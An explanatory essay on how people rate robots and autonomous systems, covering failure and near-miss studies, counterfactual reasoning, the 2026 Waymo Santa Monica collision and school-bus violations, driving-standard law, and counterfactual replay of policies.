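Results based on a single story can be misleading. In a well-known experiment by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway mine train to kill one worker instead of four, and blamed a robot for failing to divert it. Hidalgo and colleagues put the same questions to 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant.

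### From written stories to moving robots

When people say that a robot knew something, they might be speaking figuratively. Stuart and Kneer tested this by asking readers to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If readers had meant "knew" loosely, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but they didn't. However, half of them had just read "Jarvis knows this", so their agreement may partly reflect careful reading.

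Somebody watching a robot carry hot water past a child isn't told whether it has detected the child. They have to work this out from its movements, and may get it wrong. The farm experiment gives an idea of how much a rater's judgement would change if they believed that the robot knew about a risk, but it doesn't show which movements would lead them to believe this or how often they would be right.

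Hidalgo and colleagues accept that results from written stories may not carry over to encounters with real robots. They chose stories because these allow large samples and a wide range of situations, including disasters that nobody could stage. They add that reading a story resembles hearing about robots in the news or on social media, which will be one of the main ways people encounter robots in the coming decades. Raters who watch films of robots see the behaviour instead of reading a description of it.

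Raters usually read or hear something about a robot before they watch it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a marketing team could describe a machine so as to influence how people judge its mistakes. If their result holds for filmed robots, a laboratory that introduces its robot as able to plan ahead could get milder ratings for a spill than one that calls the same robot a programmed arm.

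## How people rate robots that fail fluently, freeze or nearly cause harm

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people short videos of a robot arm failing in several ways. Viewers had to work out for themselves what went wrong. The study measured how much each failure changed their willingness to bet money on the robot.

### Bets on a robot arm

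The arm's task was to pick up a disposable water bottle and put it in a bin. Each of 326 people saw one of eleven videos. One video showed a plain success, five showed failures, and five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success. The researchers took their types of failure from a classification of human error:

- A *slip* is a good plan badly carried out. The arm's gripper didn't open, so it pushed the bottle instead of picking it up.
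- A *lapse* is a good plan that gets lost along the way. The arm moved to the bottle, froze for 15 seconds and went back to its resting position.
- A *mistake* is a wrong plan. The arm put a reusable thermos in the bin, put a stapler in the bin, or put a marker pen in a mug.

The thermos and stapler videos show *wrong-object failures*, in which a robot performs the requested action on the wrong object. In the marker video, the destination is also wrong. A person controlled the arm remotely in every video, but the researchers didn't tell viewers this.

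Each participant started with $10 and bet $2 before each video, either on the robot or on a fair coin. They lost the $2 if the robot failed or the coin went against them, so it made sense to choose the robot only if they thought it had at least an even chance. They also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, which gives a *signed confidence* between −5 and 5. The effect of a video is then:

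change = signed confidence after the video − signed confidence before it

Suppose someone bets on the robot with a confidence of 4, watches it freeze, and then bets on the coin with a confidence of 2. Their signed confidence has gone from 4 to −2, a change of −6. Violette and colleagues call the measure strictly objective because money is at stake, but the money depends only on the choice between robot and coin, not on the confidence rating.

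| What the robot did | Change after the failure alone | Change after the failure and a success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle (slip) | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze (lapse) | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug (mistake) | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin (mistake) | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a thermos in the bin (mistake) | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A plain success raised signed confidence by 1.31.

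The slip did the most damage and the thermos mistake did none, but the evidence that the five failures differ is weak. A test comparing them gave p = 0.034. The researchers had planned three tests, which made a false positive more likely, and correcting for this gave q = 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. The average for each failure also has a standard error of more than 0.8, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order of the slip and the freeze.

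The thermos group strongly influences this result. If we recalculate the test from the published averages without it, p rises to about 0.13. The group is also the hardest to interpret, because 42% of viewers who watched the thermos go into the bin said that the robot had successfully moved the plastic bottle, which was still on the table. The original protocol included only this type of mistake, and the researchers added the stapler and the marker to see how people would react to a clearer one.

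Viewers may therefore have seemed lenient towards the thermos mistake partly because they weren't paying attention. It is harder to confuse a stapler with a bottle, but only 3 of the 30 people who saw the stapler video gave the failure as a reason for their next bet, compared with 14 of 30 after the slip. One of them wrote that they believed in the robot's abilities but were "not so sure it will pick up the right item". Violette and colleagues suggest that viewers may give partial credit. A robot that bins a stapler has shown it can put something in the bin, while one that puts a marker in a mug has got both the object and the destination wrong. Some viewers of the marker video thought the robot was disobeying, so they were judging its intentions as well as its skill.

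It isn't clear that the lenient viewers were wrong. Moving a stapler smoothly shows that a robot can grasp and release things, which the slip does not. But a robot that mistakes a stapler for a bottle may well do so again on the same table. We can't tell from the experiment which fault was more likely to recur, because everyone's next two videos showed successes. Learned reward models also sometimes credit runs with the wrong object, and that error can then affect how a robot behaves.

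### When a later success makes up for a failure

A failure followed by a success had about the same effect as a plain success. The six groups whose video included a success did not differ significantly (p = 0.54), although with about 30 people per group, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

By ignoring the first failure, these viewers were in effect scoring the outcome. That is sensible if the only question is whether the bottle ends up in the bin. But if the robot had been holding a cup of hot water, a slip on the first attempt could have scalded somebody, and a second attempt would not have undone the harm.

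After two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those who had first seen only a failure were still less confident on average than everyone else (3.88 compared with 4.58). The failure may have had a lasting effect, or the gap may exist because these participants had seen two successes and the others had seen three.

Someone standing next to the robot might also have stopped it as soon as it reached for the stapler, and would never have seen it recover.

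### Danger to people on a railway line

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, studied ratings of a system whose errors, unlike the robot arm's, could kill people. Participants saw sequences of ten still images of people near railway tracks. Red patches marked the people an AI system had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the patches by hand to control the errors. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. She ran three experiments, each with 33 new participants.

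An instruction video explained that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge risks, such as whether somebody might step onto the tracks. On that basis, missing a person on the platform should have been as bad as missing an equally visible person on the tracks. But the ratings depended more on where the missed person stood than on any other factor that Müller tested. These are the averages from her third experiment, in which perfect detection scored 95.8:

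| Position of the missed person | Under 40 metres away | 40 to 80 metres | Over 80 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the train's profile (where the train would hit them) | 44.8 | 60.4 | 67.7 |
| Outside the train's profile | 75.0 | 82.0 | 84.9 |

The gap between the extremes is 40 points, and it was slightly wider in the first two experiments (36.3 to 81.9, and 38.3 to 80.1).

Visibility could explain part of this, because people far away look small and missing them is easier to excuse. But in the first experiment, the AI also missed people who were in plain sight. Ratings for those misses were about 45 if the person was inside the train's profile and about 65 if not. In the second experiment, false alarms got better ratings than misses, but for people and objects outside the train's profile, this was true only at close range. Both results suggest that raters were thinking about a collision.

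No train hit anybody in the images. The raters worked out the possible harm from where people stood, so raters can mark down a dangerous error even when nobody is hurt. That is encouraging if human raters are meant to catch risky behaviour early.

The ratings still depended partly on luck. Two detectors might each miss one person in fifty, regardless of where the person is. If the first happens to miss someone on the tracks and the second misses someone on the platform, the first will get a much lower rating, even though it is no worse at its job. This luck comes from the situation the detector faced rather than from the result. An engineer choosing between the two should discount it, but a railway company deciding whether a whole train is safe has good reason to treat some misses as worse than others.

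Raters also gave no extra credit for spotting people in danger. Many started from full marks and took points off for errors. If people rate robots the same way, a robot that skilfully avoids a child may score no higher than one that never came near a child.

A few misses had a large effect on how people rated a whole sequence. In Müller's third experiment, raters gave sequences with missed people 71.5 as a whole, but gave the individual images in them an average of 78.7. They judged missing someone in three images out of ten about as harshly as missing them in all ten. With the robot arm, by contrast, a later success made up for an earlier failure. This is probably because a bottle ends up in the bin even if it takes two attempts, but a train can hit someone during the few seconds when its detector has lost them.

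### Near-misses that look like successes

Müller's raters could see a sign of danger, such as a person on the tracks without a red patch. In many near-misses, nothing looks wrong. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near-miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. Robot A's delivery of hot water, with its 10% chance of a spill, fits this definition and would look ordinary on film.

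Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near-misses than from obvious failures. Managers count a near-miss as a success, so they feel safer afterwards, even though the statistical risk may be no lower. Expertise does not seem to prevent this. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts and members of the public both took fewer precautions against a flood or possible hurricane after a near-miss with one.

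A near-miss can also make people more careful. According to Tinsley and colleagues, people who see it as a disaster that did not occur conclude that they are well protected and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened conclude that they are vulnerable and prepare. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because some trees happen to stand in the way. The owner may decide that the house is in a safe place, or that only the trees saved it.

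Telling people what harm could have followed pushes them towards the second view. Dillon believes this makes the danger more vivid without much changing how likely people think it was. If so, raters who are told that a route carried a 10% risk may also need to hear what a spill would have done to the child.

The evidence on complacency is mixed. Dillon describes a study of Hurricane Fran, which came soon after Hurricane Bertha had missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead. The researchers found no evidence that people who had evacuated for nothing stayed at home the second time, although they had expected that this might happen. All of this work is about how people protect themselves, which may differ from how they rate somebody else's conduct.

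How people judge a robot on film probably depends on what they can see. A cup that tilts, slops water over the rim and rights itself looks like a near-accident, while one that passes smoothly over a wet floor looks like a success, even if the chance of a spill was the same.

What looks close can also be safe. Suppose that two robot arms move past a vase. The first aims to pass 5 centimetres away, and its position varies with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The second aims to pass 30 centimetres away, with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of hitting the vase are:

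first arm: P(error greater than 5 standard deviations) ≈ 0.00003%

second arm: P(error greater than 1.5 standard deviations) ≈ 7%

Somebody who watched one run of each would probably find the first arm more alarming, although the second is far more dangerous.

Experiments on lotteries confirm that people can judge how close an outcome came separately from how probable it was. In *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss*, Dessalles (2011) showed 89 people a dot that moved along a strip and stopped just outside a winning zone or further away. The chance of winning was the same each time, but people thought the loser would be more disappointed in some cases than in others, and distance didn't fully explain their answers. These experiments involved missed prizes, and people may respond differently to avoided harm.

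### Judging by what would have happened

A viewer has to imagine a safe delivery going differently to see it as a near-miss. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) argues that people routinely imagine such alternatives when they decide what caused something. In his *counterfactual simulation model*, the mind runs a rough simulation of the world with one thing changed.

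Suppose that ball A hits ball B, and ball B rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, people imagine the scene without A and work out where B would have gone. They can't be certain, so the model adds random variation to B's path and repeats the simulation many times. The strength of the judgement is:

certainty that A was the cause = share of simulations without A in which B misses the gate

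If B misses in three simulations out of four, the model assigns a 75% probability that A was the cause. These simulations happen in the observer's head, though engineers can run simulations of a robot for a similar purpose.

To test the model, Gerstenberg and his collaborators asked one group whether B would have missed the gate without A, and another whether A caused B to go through. Their answers correlated almost perfectly across 18 animations (r = 0.96). The researchers also made pairs of animations in which the balls collided in exactly the same way, but without A, B would have gone through the gate in one and missed it in the other. People's answers about causes differed strongly within these pairs, so they can't have been judging only what they saw.

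People judge responsibility by combining this kind of simulation with a guess about intention. In one set of animations, a blue figure pulls a block aside and a red figure reaches a star in time. Viewers thought blue was much less responsible for red's success if red could have used another opening. But when red failed and would have failed anyway, viewers still held blue responsible if blue seemed to be trying to get in the way.

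Judging a near-miss takes a slightly different simulation, because the harm never happened. In *Understanding “almost”*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum asked 40 people whether a boy's ball had "almost reached" a target. In some pictures a wall stood just in front of the target, so a ball rolling along the ground would have needed a much harder throw to clear it, while a ball thrown high would have needed only a little more force. Across eight pictures, people's answers correlated more strongly with the extra force required (r = 0.94) than with the distance between the ball and the target (r = 0.82). By this standard, a robot almost knocks over a vase if a small change in its movement would have knocked it over, regardless of the distance between them.

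Expectations also matter. In a darts experiment, people were more willing to say that a player had "almost hit" the centre if they had seen the player's poor practice throws. Merely adding a sentence about the boy's usual performance to the ball pictures made no difference. If this carries over to robots, footage of earlier runs may influence raters more than a written description does, and people may notice a near-miss more readily when they expect a robot to be safe than when they expect an accident. Both suggestions are speculative, because these players were trying to hit a target, not to avoid harm.

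The model may explain why some near-misses go unnoticed. Gerstenberg describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they watched the balls. Among those asked whether A caused or prevented the result, about a quarter of the rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A. Among those asked only where B ended up relative to the gate, 8% did. A rater who is asked whether a robot finished its task may likewise give little thought to what could have gone wrong. It would be harder to judge whether the robot endangered anyone without thinking about that.

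Müller's raters may have used a simpler method than simulation. When they explained their ratings, they often mentioned whether somebody was on the tracks, but fewer than 1% of explanations mentioned what that person might do next. They may have simulated a collision without describing it, or followed a rule that people on tracks are in danger. Gerstenberg acknowledges that researchers have so far applied his model to fairly simple scenes, with few objects and short time spans.

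There is very little direct evidence about how people rate near-misses by robots. None of the eleven videos of the robot arm shows one, and Müller's participants rated a detector. The closest test is Stuart and Kneer's farm story, whose readers blamed the robot more after the near-miss than after real harm. If they had seen the near-miss as a success, they should have blamed the robot less. But readers were told that only rain had prevented the harm, which encouraged them to think of a disaster that almost happened. The story also had no version in which the fertiliser was safe, so we can't tell from it whether people rate a robot's near-miss any lower than an uneventful run. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same robot on a safe route, on a risky route where nothing goes wrong, and on a risky route where somebody gets hurt.

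## A robotaxi collision compared with a simulated human driver

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxi, said an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed. The claim rests on a *counterfactual rollout*, a simulation of what would have happened with a different action, agent or chance event. Waymo changed the agent, but one critic thinks the important difference lies in an earlier action, the choice of how fast to drive past a school.

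### The collision and the investigations

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the fullest official account. It draws on video from the taxi and a school camera. At about 8:30 in the morning, the taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car on the side away from the taxi, went round the front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The taxi braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries.

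The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

The disputed figures come from Waymo, whose *A commitment to transparency and road safety* states that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The NTSB gives the same starting speed but no impact speed. The Robot Report pointed out that the 14-mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

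If both figures are right, the difference matters a great deal. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed:

(14 / 6)² ≈ 5.4

The simulated human's car would have had at least 5.4 times as much kinetic energy at impact as the robotaxi. Injuries don't rise in exact proportion to energy, but most people would prefer the slower impact.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. This is a question about process, since a low impact speed does not show whether the car was driven with appropriate caution.

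Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March 2026. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars choose a speed in school zones, and requested video and any simulations of the crash, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. A local report by Newton, *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, says the NTSB concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's page contains no such finding.

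Newton also argues that the car was probably breaking the 15-mph limit moments before the crash. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, it needed about 12 feet to slow from 17 to 6 mph. In that case, it started braking about 28 feet beyond the end of the 15-mph zone. It could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph over those 28 feet, so it may have obeyed both limits.

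### How the reference driver works

Waymo did not name its "peer-reviewed model" in its statement, but KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links the phrase to a September 2022 Waymo post about benchmarking. That year, Waymo published a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which represents someone who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger.

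*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses this reference driver to test new software. The tests cover only situations where someone else does something surprising and the car has to respond. Waymo simulates the same situation with the software and with the reference driver, then compares the collisions and the risk of serious injury.

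The simulated driver needs a response time, and measuring one requires a moment at which to start the clock. In a laboratory that might be when a light comes on, but real traffic often has no such signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the solution that Engström and colleagues proposed. The clock starts when the driver first has evidence that something unexpected is happening, and the evidence then builds up until the need to respond is clear. The time this takes is the *ramp-up time*. The reference driver's response time follows a straight line:

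response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The researchers estimate the constants a and b from human drivers. The ramp-up time is shorter, and the response therefore faster, when a child darts out than when a car drifts slowly across a lane marking.

Once the response time has passed, the reference driver takes evasive action, which Waymo's researchers also modelled on human data. The simulation tests braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. A real driver has to pick one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would turn out.

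This is a demanding standard for reactions. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives this well all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. When Waymo put the reference driver into reconstructions of real fatal crashes, in place of the driver who had to respond, the reference driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

But applying the model sometimes takes expert judgement, and small differences in judgement could affect the Santa Monica result. With constant braking at 7 metres per second squared, a simulated human who hits the girl at 14 mph starts braking only 0.3 seconds after the taxi. If the human's response time began a tenth of a second earlier, the impact speed would fall from 14 mph to about 12. Waymo's statement does not specify when the response time began or how hard the simulated human braked.

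Waymo also designed the test to score software on groups of related scenarios rather than to judge a single crash. Kusano and colleagues accept that no software will beat the reference driver in every variation. Doing better in one crash is therefore much weaker evidence about the software than doing better on average over many simulated episodes.

### What the comparison leaves unchanged

Every counterfactual changes something and holds the rest fixed. An earlier safety report, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), used simulations to test whether Waymo's software would have crashed if the human operators on board its test cars had not taken over. For Santa Monica, Waymo replaced the software with a simulated human driver "in this same situation". This most naturally means that the human starts at 17 mph and from the same position, so the comparison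 measures only the reaction.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to this in Axios' *Robot vs. human*. He argues that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and not needed a panic stop, or would have taken another route. He also notes that young drivers have faster reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

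We can estimate how much the approach speed mattered. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every foot. Treating "under 6 mph" as exactly 6, the taxi's fell by:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car that approached at 15.9 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just as it reached the girl. At 15 mph, the speed limit that applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare.

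The same method works for the simulated human. The square of the human's speed falls by only 17² − 14² = 93 before the collision. The other 160 is the braking lost to the slower response, and because a slower car covers less ground during a delay, this loss shrinks in proportion to the approach speed v:

taxi: impact speed² = v² − 253

human: impact speed² = v² − 253 + 160 × (v / 17)

If the result is zero or less, the car stops in time.

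| Approach speed | Taxi's impact speed | Attentive human's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | just under 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

An attentive human who approached at 13 mph would have hit the girl at about the same speed as the taxi did. So the taxi's faster reaction had the same effect as approaching about 4 mph slower, and a driver with ordinary reflexes could have matched it by slowing down a little more for the school.

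These figures are rough because they assume that the brakes reach full force at once, nobody swerves, the taxi starts braking at the same point whatever its speed, and the girl ends up in the same place. The last two assumptions probably make slowing down look less useful than it was. A slower taxi would have travelled a shorter distance before its brakes came on. The girl was also crossing from the taxi's left and had almost passed its front when it hit her, so a taxi that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her.

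Timing can favour a fast car too. A taxi doing 25 mph from the corner might have passed the gap before the girl reached it, but that would have been luck, which a comparison of driving quality should exclude. It therefore makes sense to keep the distance between the car and the girl the same when she comes into view, as Waymo seems to have done. The comparison should still include the approach speed, because the software chose it.

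Waymo could reply that fixing the speed also leaves out an advantage of its cars. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted by KQED, said that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones while many humans don't. A human driving past at 25 mph, the legal limit at the point of impact, would have hit the girl at nearly full speed even with perfect attention. A test of whether children are safer with Waymo's cars than with the drivers they would replace should have the reference driver approach at the speeds people actually drive on that street.

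To judge how well the software drove, we should look at the options it had. Halpern's formula for blame compares an act with each alternative that the agent had. The taxi could have approached at 12 mph, but it couldn't have reacted like a human, so the 14-mph figure doesn't describe one of its alternatives.

Driving at 12 mph instead of 17 would have added only five seconds over 300 feet. Whether the taxi should have slowed down depends on how likely a child was to run out, given what the car could have detected before one did. There were strong clues that a child might, since the taxi had just left the front of a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

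The collision should carry little weight in this judgement. If 17 mph was too fast, it was also too fast for every taxi that passed a similar queue at that speed that morning without hitting anyone. Faulting only the taxi that hit a child would be outcome bias.

### Passing stopped school buses

Waymo's cars in Austin broke a Texas law that requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The Austin school district used cameras mounted on its buses to document 19 violations in the first months of the 2025–26 school year. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January 2026, with nine more in Atlanta.

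The official records describe no injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a mandatory filing with NHTSA, lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. That is the company's own account, but the NTSB also found no crash in the case it has described in detail.

Some of the violations were near-misses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to the Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

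According to the recall report, Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear its path. A bystander would probably have thought the cars were impatient. Their actual goal was reasonable, but the law required them to stay still, so an intent score based on that goal would have been too generous.

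A later violation happened differently, through a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. The company, however, had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past the bus.

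Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. CBS News reports in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. He may be right, but the totals can't show this because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. We would need to know how many violations each group committed per stopped bus it met.

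NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. The next month Topka, who directs its defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would stop running at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept running at those times, according to the district, but in December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo says it had already finished installing the fix on 17 November.

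The violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix.

This sounds like proof that the fix failed, but it isn't quite. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and roughly nine months of school followed before NHTSA opened its review. If violations per month had fallen by two-thirds, and NHTSA had counted over the whole period, 60% of them would still have come afterwards:

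9 × 1 / (9 × 1 + 2 × 3) = 0.6

The fix may therefore have helped a good deal, although it clearly did not end the problem.

NHTSA could act without waiting for a collision or simulating a human driver, because the law specifies what a driver must do and the cameras recorded the cars not doing it. Such a rule allows a process score that doesn't depend on whether a child happened to step out. It also reveals near-misses that might otherwise be mistaken for ordinary driving.

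Such a score is weak because it treats every violation alike. Passing a bus while a student is in the road is much more dangerous than passing one after everyone has boarded. According to Waymo's recall report, the cars could still detect and avoid people as they drove past. A rule also can't help where the law leaves the decision to the driver, as in Santa Monica, where 17 mph was legal at the point of impact but may still have been too fast.

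### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 treats driving as careless if it falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, given the circumstances the driver could be expected to know about. This is a judgement of process, so a court could find that somebody drove too fast past a school even though they were under the speed limit and hit no one.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the idea to machines. To qualify as self-driving in Great Britain, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The government must publish safety principles aimed at making such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a few illegal passes of a school bus would not automatically disqualify a vehicle, but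 frequent ones could.

The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it needs further regulations before it takes effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. How strict the standard is will depend largely on the safety principles and how regulators test for them.

International rules show how such a standard can become narrower once engineers have to test it. United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, and requires them to perform at least as well as a careful and competent human. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the regulation represents this human with two driver models, one based on reaction time. A simulation then sorts situations by whether the model crashes. It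 is fairly easy to simulate competence in an emergency this way, but harder to simulate the care that prevents one.

Waymo's model has the same gap. Kusano and colleagues defend it as a definition of reasonable driving, by which they mean attentive and unimpaired driving, but an attentive, unimpaired driver can still go past a school too fast. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise existing simulation tests for concentrating on collision avoidance and propose a framework that covers more of driving behaviour.

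In the Santa Monica case, a test of care could start the simulation when the taxi leaves the stop sign in front of the school, instead of when the girl appears. The reference driver would then have to choose a speed, seeing the queue of cars but not knowing whether a child would run out. The simulation would also need to vary when and where a child appeared, and include runs in which none did. Otherwise a driver who crawled past every parked car would always score best, because the test would not include the time lost on the many mornings when nobody runs into the road.

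## Scoring a policy over many simulated runs

A simulation that varies where a child appears, and whether one appears at all, no longer concerns one collision in Santa Monica. It measures how well the software drives past schools in general. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, define this kind of score for robot arms as an average over environments. With chance events written out separately, it is:

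expected score = average of score(policy, situation, chance events)

The situation is everything in place when a run starts, such as the furniture, the objects and the instruction. Chance events are later events that the robot doesn't control, such as a wheel slipping. If a dry delivery scores 1 and a spill scores 0, robot A's policy has an expected score of 0.90 and robot B's has 0.99, even though A delivered its water and B spilled. Nobody can calculate the expected score exactly for a real kitchen, so evaluators estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the scores.

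The expected score predicts how a policy will do in new runs, where the situation and the luck both vary. It doesn't show what would have happened in one particular run if one thing had been different. B's route is safer on average, but A's route might have avoided a spill on the occasion when B spilled. Waymo asked this kind of question about Santa Monica when it kept the scene and replaced its software with a reference driver.

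### Replaying one run

To answer questions about a single run, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, use a *structural causal model*. It divides the world into hidden chance events, which the agent can't influence, and fixed rules that turn those events and the agent's actions into results. Once we know the chance events, nothing random is left, so we can replay the run with a change:

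1. Infer the hidden chance events from what happened.
2. Change the action or the agent, and leave everything else alone.
3. Replay the run with the same chance events.

Suppose we want to know whether A's route would have avoided a spill in the run where B spilled. We could represent luck as a hidden number between 0 and 1, and assume that low numbers are bad for both routes. B spills if the number is below 0.01, and A spills if it is below 0.10. B spilled, so the number was below 0.01, and A would have spilled too.

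We could also give each route its own hidden number, so that we can't infer anything about A's route from B's spill. Or we could assume that A's route spills only when the number is above 0.90.

| Assumption about luck | Chance that A's route would have spilled in B's run |
|---|---|
| The same conditions endanger both routes | 100% |
| Each route has its own hazards | 10% |
| Conditions that are bad for one route are good for the other | 0% |

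All three models give A's route a 10% spill rate and B's a 1% spill rate. We can't tell the models apart by recording more deliveries, because each delivery takes only one route. If we replay all of B's runs on A's route, including the dry ones, the models give different results for individual runs, but each gives an average spill rate of 10%. Buesing and colleagues prove the general result that if the model is correct, averaging the replays over recorded runs gives the new policy's expected score.

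An engineer who inspected the floor might find a puddle on B's route and none on A's, which would be evidence that the routes have separate hazards. Even without an inspection, the spill rates imply that if A had spilled, B's route would have stayed dry with a probability of at least 90%, because B's route spills only a tenth as often as A's.

The problem gets worse when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%. A different action would change these to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. If the second outcome occurred, one model gives the third outcome as the result of the different action and another gives the fourth, although both models match all the probabilities.

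Oberst and Sontag propose an assumption called *counterfactual stability*. A replay may switch to another outcome only if the new action multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the probability of the outcome that occurred. This excludes the third outcome, because the new action makes it less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. The assumption is intuitive, but they acknowledge that data can't confirm it.

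Replaying real runs can be more reliable than inventing new ones. Buesing and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with most of the board hidden. A model that generated starting positions often produced unsolvable puzzles, so it misjudged how well policies would do. When a model instead inferred the starting position from a full recorded game, the estimates were accurate. However, the researchers had given it the exact rules of the game, which nobody has for a real setting such as a kitchen.

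A mistake in the rules can make the replays dangerously wrong. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, treated by a nearly ideal doctor, and trained a new treatment policy on the records. They hid the patients' blood glucose and whether they had diabetes. The new policy was worse than the doctor, but it scored better in both fresh simulations and replays. In 10% of cases, the patient had died under the doctor's care but probably survived in the replays.

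The individual replays helped expose the mistake. One showed the new policy stopping treatment and the patient going home, but their chart showed dangerously low glucose at the time. A reviewer who saw only the average would have had no reason to look for a problem.

### Gemini Robotics in a generated world

Engineers usually simulate a robot with a physics simulator, which has a digital copy of every object and equations for how things move. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these simulators take a lot of manual work for each new scene and handle soft objects poorly. A *world model* instead learns from recordings to predict what happens next. Many newer ones generate video of what the robot's cameras would see after each action.

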